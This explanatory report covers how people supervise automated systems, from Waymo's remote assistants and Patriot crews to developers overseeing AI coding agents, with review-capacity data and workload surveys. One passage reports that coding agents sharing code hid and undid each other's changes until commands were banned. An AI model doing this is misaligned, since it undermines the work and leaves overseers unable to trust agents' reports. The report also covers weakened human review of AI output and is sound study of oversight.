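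Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures but did not mention adding assistants. Fewer requests for help should shorten the queues in the next blackout, provided the cars correctly judge when they don't need it. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage the network connecting the cars to their assistants.

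### A wrong answer from a distance: Austin, January 2026

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

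1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had already responded correctly, but the assistant's answer, which was meant to resolve the car's uncertainty, led the car to make a mistake.

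The assistants again had a wide span of control, and they joined each case without having seen what led up to it. Missing context may explain the mistake, but the NTSB has not reported what the assistant could see, how long they took or how busy they were. Its account is preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, and their drivers could see the road directly. Some may have missed the signals and others may have ignored them, so being on the scene did not guarantee a correct decision.

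Software also contributed to the wider pattern. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 earlier cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo traced some incidents to a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 cars in December. The January incident happened after that update, and the NTSB is also investigating one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

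In Austin, an assistant's wrong "no" sent a stationary car past children boarding a bus. A wrong "yes" would have done much less harm, because the car would have waited until someone corrected the answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that releases a car from a safe stop near a school bus. This would double the staff time spent on those questions and lengthen the queue during a blackout.

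### How the failures relate to demand and to the goals

Neither too much work nor too little explains all of these cases. The table gives the main mechanism in each case and a second one that contributed or may have contributed.

| Case | Demand on the person beforehand | Main mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Low for 19 minutes | Inattention under low demand | Too little time: about one second after she looked up |
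| Patriot | Long quiet periods, then a minute to decide | Too little time to check or take over | Decision made without the wider context |
| Littoral combat ship | High for months | Work moved to others or into rest time | Equipment failures that added work |
| San Francisco | Unpublished, then a sudden surge | Simultaneous requests | Waiting cars that blocked other cars |
| Austin | Unpublished | Wrong advice, possibly given without context | Unknown |

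The Patriot crews could also go in the first row. Hawley recalls that in 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such a crew's workload would look very low if averaged over a day.

A lower taskload was not the main goal in any of these cases. Uber wanted more test cars, the Army wanted faster engagements, the Navy wanted lower costs, and Waymo's assistants serve a large fleet. The quiet job in Tempe was a side effect of automation, and Uber had responded to it by removing a colleague. The Tempe accident therefore does not show what happens when an employer deliberately uses automation to give people an easier job, with breaks and someone to talk to.

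The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot's decisions, while Waymo reduced its cars' need for human confirmation. These opposite remedies can both be sensible. Patriot crews had few engagements to judge, so closer involvement would have required little attention, though it might take too long in a mass attack. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, had more questions than they could answer promptly.

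The precautions a mountain rescue service would need depend on how many self-flying drones each operator supervises. With one drone, the service could pair the operator with a colleague to guard against inattention. With six, it would need a second operator on call, or drones that can land safely without advice, in case all six need help at once. With either number, an operator who sees only one picture may wrongly tell a drone to ignore a walker.

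### What accident evidence cannot show

Accident investigators seldom have comparable records of days when nothing went wrong. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB established where the operator was looking on the night of the crash, but Uber had checked video too infrequently to establish how often other operators looked at their phones on safe trips.

Nobody can calculate how much distraction adds to the risk from accident reports alone, without knowing how often operators are distracted on all trips. Suppose operators were distracted in 40 of 50 accidents. If they are also distracted on 80% of all trips, distraction makes no difference. If they are distracted on only 20%, a distracted trip is 16 times as likely to end in an accident as an undistracted one.

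Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge people. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. During a war, the officer had to work out which track was false, which the board already knew. The NTSB was more careful in Tempe, allowing for the bend in the road when it estimated what an attentive driver could have seen, though it still knew exactly where the danger was.

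Explanations based on human psychology are especially easy to fit to a known outcome. An investigator can attribute a missed fault to the operator's complacency and a needless intervention to distrust. A prediction made beforehand is better evidence. Hawley says that in 1992, 11 years before the shoot-downs, he warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and that he wrote a paper on the subject. But the paper was unpublished at the time, and his account of the warning appeared 25 years later. There is also no list of similar warnings that turned out to be wrong about other systems.

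Even a thorough inquiry may not determine how much each cause contributed to an accident. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors for the Tornado without ranking them, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Changes made after an accident rarely make this clearer. Uber brought back the second operator at the same time as it lowered the speed, changed the software and installed new cameras, so later safe driving could not show which change mattered.

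The largest gap in the evidence is how many failures the same designs prevented. Patriot is an exception, because it had few targets and many other sensors were observing them. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slower, more manual control might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through. For Tempe, the NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, most of them caused by other drivers, but does not count the times an operator took over and avoided a collision. In Austin, a correct answer about a school bus would not have appeared in any public report.

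Employers could collect the missing figures during normal work. The rescue service could log every time an operator corrects a drone, answers late or gives wrong advice, whether or not any harm follows. After a year, it could compare those rates for operators with one, four and six drones.

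## Evidence from people who supervise AI agents at work

A drone that waits for its operator drains its battery, and a robotaxi that waits may block a street. An AI agent that stops to ask a question usually loses nothing but time, so its supervisor can often answer after lunch. (There are exceptions. An agent with permission to send payments or delete files can do damage in seconds.)

The harder part of supervising an AI agent comes after it has finished, when someone has to read and judge the text, program or decision it produced. This is harder than checking whether a drone has flown its route, and a mistake may trigger no alarm. An insurer, for example, may learn of a wrongly settled claim only when the customer complains, and may never learn of one wrongly settled in the customer's favour.

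### Specifying, monitoring, answering and reviewing

An agent's supervisor spends time specifying the task, monitoring progress, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. Fan-out and the economists' span formula leave out reviewing, which can take longer than everything else.

The insurer's clerk could supervise 50 agents by spending six minutes on each of the 20% of claims that they cannot settle, or 1.2 minutes per claim on average. Now suppose that the clerk also reads some of the claims that the agents settled alone, at three minutes each. (Claims arrive in a standard form, so the example ignores specifying and monitoring.)

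| Settled claims the clerk reads | Answering, per claim | Reviewing, per claim | Agents per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 min | 0 | 50 |
| One in ten | 1.2 min | 0.24 min | 41 |
| Half | 1.2 min | 1.2 min | 25 |
| All | 1.2 min | 2.4 min | 16 |

Better agents widen a clerk's span of control much less when the clerk reads every claim. Halving the share of claims that agents refer to the clerk doubles the number of agents the clerk can supervise if the clerk reads only those claims. The same change raises the number only from 16 to 18 for a clerk who reads everything, because each claim that no longer needs an answer still needs a review.

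Faster agents wouldn't help this clerk get through more claims. If each agent handled two claims an hour instead of one, the clerk could supervise only eight agents instead of 16. When people supervise AI agents, the number of finished tasks a person can judge in an hour is therefore a more useful limit than the number of agents.

### More code, but few more releases

Most of the measurements come from software development, where the tools record every change. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one of the best-known early trials. It had experienced open-source developers work with and without AI on tasks chosen at random. According to Dubach's summary, they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

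METR's later follow-up, with newer tools, suggested a speed-up. METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers did not want to take part, or held back some of their tasks, if they might have to work without AI. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of the tools, but the gap between how fast developers believed they were and their measured times is a reason for caution about any survey in which people estimate how productive AI has made them.

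*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set its engineers a target of doubling their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for checking before they join the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

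It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as use increased. Their main estimate is that output was 1.46 times its earlier level at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods gave average effects from 14% to 42%, and one of the stricter methods showed no statistically significant effect.

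Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. But AI may write more code to do the same thing, and nobody measured what the extra code accomplished.

The gain was also concentrated in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in those started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's early result, which came from developers working on mature projects.

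*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to compare coding activity with releases, the finished versions that go out to users. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also had agents that they direct step by step, and 180% with agents that work by themselves. Releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not.

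Quartz (2026) gives figures for the middle generation of tools that show where the gain shrinks. Lines of code rose by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and releases by 20%. (These appear to be the effects of those tools alone, whereas the 140% includes the effect of the earlier ones.)

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below one means that each is of little use without more of the other. In the standard formula, with equal weights for AI (A) and human effort (H), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

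output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI's and people's contributions both double, output doubles. If only the AI's contribution doubles, output rises by 21%. However much the AI's contribution grows, output rises by no more than 26% if people's contribution stays the same. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but the calculation shows how a near-tripling of code could produce so few additional releases.

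Review is only one possible bottleneck. Someone also has to test the code, decide which features customers want and choose a release date. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks will publish 26 a year no matter how much code goes into each. App use has stayed flat, which suggests that bigger releases are not the whole explanation.

### What happened to review

At the company He and colleagues studied, the code did pass review. By the end of the study, about 90% of changes were labeled "AI-authored", and the total number submitted was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were longer.

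The table combines the growth in volume with the share of changes that received each kind of review. The counts are calculated from a starting volume of 100 changes.

| What people did with a change | Share before | Share after | Changes before | Changes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
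| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Each reviewer therefore commented on only about 11% more changes than before but approved almost twice as many without comment. He and colleagues found much the same for the median reviewer, who kept commenting on about three changes a month while silent approvals doubled. People's capacity for careful review hardly grew, and most of the additional code received a quick approval or no human review at all. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the figures cannot show exactly how much scrutiny was lost.)

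The company filled the gap with software. The share of changes that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Changes that received human comments also took longer to pass. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays came back down mainly because fewer changes went through careful human review.

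A manager who looked only at the number of merged changes would have seen a success and missed that review had become thinner. It is unclear whether this did any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and those who made AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings suggest that quality did not collapse, but they don't account for faults that nobody has noticed yet, and thinner review makes it more likely that a fault stays unnoticed.

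The two studies show different effects of the same shortage of review capacity. Finished work queues up if reviewers insist on reading everything, but letting it through without a full read shifts the risk to users. An employer can therefore record a very wide span of control just by letting people check less.

Dubach reports a similar pattern from another source, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review took 91% longer. The teams being compared may also have differed in ways other than AI use.

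### One engineer, 64 agents and 11 days

The most detailed account of one person running many agents comes from Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. In May 2026, he had agents translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, a job he thought would have taken a small team a full year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he needed about 50 automated workflows, running continuously over 11 days.

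His preparation was mostly specification:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with the AI model how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, and had it write the result down as a guide.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed their answers, and Sumner read the resulting documents himself.
3. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

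Within about two minutes of the full run starting, agents sharing one copy of the code began to hide and undo each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the work among four copies, each with 16 agents. At their fastest, these 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner could not have read all the code, because the new version added more than a million lines in 11 days, or about 63 a minute around the clock. He spent most of the time reading the agents' reports and looking for signs of trouble. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

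At least two other agents reviewed each piece of code. They were instructed to assume that it was wrong and did not see the reasoning of the agent that had written it. One error they caught would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The code looked plausible and passed the automatic check that every Rust program must pass before it can run, so a hurried human might have approved it.

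Bun also had automatic tests that made about a million checks. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so agents could run them on the new version and keep working until it passed. In July, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found traces of the Rust version inside a widely used coding tool and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices. His finding confirms that the Rust version is in use, but does not show whether it has faults.

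The figure of 50 needs careful interpretation for the same reason as the drone figures. It counts workflows over 11 days, and Sumner does not say how many ran at once. The 64 agents did work at the same time, but he supervised them through a shared procedure, much as the commander of the robot swarm gave orders to groups.

Few jobs come with as much help as Sumner had. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and tests could compare the two automatically. A developer who asks an agent for a new feature has neither advantage, and a clerk with 50 claims has no automatic test of whether a settlement is fair. Sumner also knew the code exceptionally well because he wrote the first version. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he had a reason to publish a success. His account includes no measure of his workload, and one case cannot show how often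 similar attempts fail.

### Checking only some of the work

A supervisor who can't read everything can choose a random sample, which shows how often agents make mistakes but catches few of them. Suppose the insurer's clerk supervises 41 agents and reads a tenth of the claims that they settle alone. In a 40-hour week, the agents settle 1,312 such claims, and the clerk reads 131. If 5% are wrong, the clerk will find six or seven mistakes and miss about 59. If the error rate doubles, the weekly sample will contain about 13 mistakes, so the clerk will probably notice the change within a week or two.

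Targeted checks are meant to catch costly mistakes. At $30 an hour, three minutes of the clerk's time costs $1.50. If 5% of claims are wrong and the clerk spots every mistake, checking pays for itself when a mistake costs more than $30. If the clerk spots only half of them, a mistake must cost more than $60. The insurer could therefore let small claims through and have the clerk read all the large ones. It would still need to check a small random sample of the small claims, because otherwise it would never learn that the agents had become worse at them.

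Past performance is a less reliable guide to future performance for AI agents than for ordinary software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review of 240 testing practices by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), points out that an agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it, so a low error rate measured last month may no longer apply. Richard and colleagues also argue that agents become harder to supervise when they adapt and delegate to other agents, because operators understand the system less accurately and have less time to intervene. They base this argument on how such systems work and did not test any operators.

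AI reviewers can widen the span of control, but how much they help depends on whether they miss different errors than people do. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors. A person who then catches 80% of the remaining 20 would leave four. But if both miss the same errors, or if the person trusts the AI's verdict and approves the work without reading it, up to 20 remain. Sumner's reviewing agents had separate instructions and information, which should help, but they used the same company's model as the agents they reviewed.

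He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. If a company doesn't decide in advance, which changes skip review will depend on how busy its employees are that day.

### Longer hours and broader jobs

Output figures do not measure how the work feels. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They watched people at work two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews with engineers, designers and others, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

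Researchers found that AI did not free up employees' time. Laura Counts reports for the university that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended their work into more hours of the day, often without being asked. The researchers call this work intensification.

Observation is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the researchers could see some of the additional work themselves. But they studied one company, had no comparison group working without AI, and much of their evidence is what employees told them. Technology companies also changed in other ways in 2025, and some people may have worked longer because they feared for their jobs. The study describes well how work expands but gives no reliable estimate of how many hours AI adds.

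He and colleagues' records supply some numbers from a different company. They use the times at which developers submitted, saved or reviewed code.

| Measure, per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with activity per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with activity per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Activity outside the developer's usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Time from first to last activity of the day | 4.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
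| Changes submitted per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

These figures suggest that developers are working modestly longer days at a much faster pace. They probably overstate the change in hours, because a developer who submits twice as many changes has more recorded activity at all times of day. Working more days accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in output.

The records don't include workload ratings. A developer who submits 2.5 changes a day with an agent's help may have an easier day than one who wrote 1.4 by hand, or may face frequent interruptions.

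### Fatigue from overseeing AI

The largest source of ratings is a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. People described mental fog, a buzzing feeling and headaches.

The survey compared people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight with people whose work needed little. Reading and interpreting text that a model has written counts as high oversight, while letting an agent complete administrative tasks counts as low. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* gives the main results, all of them self-reported:

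- People with high oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.
- People with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors than other AI users, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25%.
- Productivity, as people judged it themselves, rose from one AI tool to two, peaked at three and fell beyond four.

The survey behind the last result counted tools rather than agents, so it doesn't establish a span of control of three. Someone who uses a chatbot, a translator and an image generator isn't supervising three agents, and a single coding tool can run 64. Chaotic jobs could also explain both why some people use more tools and why they are less productive. People can also misjudge their own productivity, as METR's developers did when they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

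Only 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The share was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, but 6% in legal departments, according to the trade site ITPro. The 14% is hard to interpret because "ever" includes people who had the problem for a single afternoon. The definition also names AI as the cause, so the answers show what people blame for their fatigue but not how tired they would have been without AI.

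BCG's finding that training and support from managers are associated with less brain fry may be correct, but BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it can profit from a problem that better management would solve.

The effects of oversight fit the experiments on automation, which found that monitoring is itself work. They also suggest that supervising agents differs from watching an automated car, which leaves drivers with too little to do. Many of these workers described having too many decisions to make. When an agent finishes quickly, its supervisor soon has something to judge, so a supervisor with several agents rarely has to wait.

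### Why the freed time fills up again

Employers' targets are the simplest explanation. The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output, and some firms go further. They cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. But announcing the target had little direct effect. At that point, factors other than a developer's own adoption of AI raised output by only about 10%, and most of the gain came months later, as people used the tools more. The target probably mattered indirectly, because many developers adopted an agent in the wave that followed it. It also gave developers a reason to spend an hour they saved on another change.

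The company that Ranganathan and Ye studied provides evidence that workers choose to take on more work themselves. It offered AI subscriptions to everyone but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro, and work still expanded. When a tool lets people do a task that used to need a specialist, they try it. A study by He and colleagues found something similar among managers, whose code output rose by 86% when they adopted AI, more than that of any group of engineers. Many of these managers had written little code before.

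Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer who founded an AI company, described an extreme case in which his agents completed so much that he kept giving them new ideas, until he had a pile of half-finished projects he could no longer make sense of. He complained that the more fragmented your attention becomes, "the less you actually ship" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*).

Choice at work is seldom entirely free, though. An employee who sees colleagues finish twice as much may try to keep up even if no manager tells them to. Many of Olsen and Wood's early participants ran fewer robots than they could have, but employees who face promotions and layoffs have more reason to run another agent.

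The third explanation is new checking work, which applies most clearly to people who review what others produce. When a developer chooses to submit twice as many changes, a colleague has to check them without having chosen the extra work. This helps explain why an organisation can seem busier even if each author finds the work easier. Yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on hardly more changes than before. Much of the additional checking did not happen, so checking cannot have absorbed all the time that AI saved.

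The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If targets fill the time, an employer can lower them. If workers fill it themselves, lower targets alone may not help, but limiting the number of tasks in progress might. If checking fills it, the employer needs more reviewers, better automatic tests or less output. A firm could find out which explanation applies by giving two similar groups the same agents, holding one group's output at its old level, and comparing the groups' hours and workload ratings. None of these studies made that comparison.

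### Where people have found relief

The clearest sign of relief in the BCG survey is that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. The Decoder explains the apparent contradiction with brain fry by distinguishing emotional exhaustion from mental fatigue. AI could reduce the first while causing the second. A person who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets may feel better about the job and still be tired after an afternoon of checking reports.

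The survey cannot show that AI caused the lower scores, since less exhausted people may be more willing to set up automation. But the result is consistent with the trials of AI scribes, which also took over a tedious part of the work and left some doctors less exhausted.

In He and colleagues' data, output doubled while the number of active days rose by only one a month, so each change took a developer less time on average. If the company had kept its old target, the developers could have met it in far fewer hours, although someone would still have had to review the code.

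BCG's researchers recommend limiting how many agents one person oversees at once and using performance measures that do not reward people for using more AI. Rogelberg reports that Ranganathan and Ye suggest doing AI-related work in set blocks of the day and pausing before difficult decisions. This schedule suits agents better than vehicles. A supervisor can respond to agents twice a day and leave them idle in between, but a remote assistant has to respond immediately when a robotaxi stops at a traffic light that is out.
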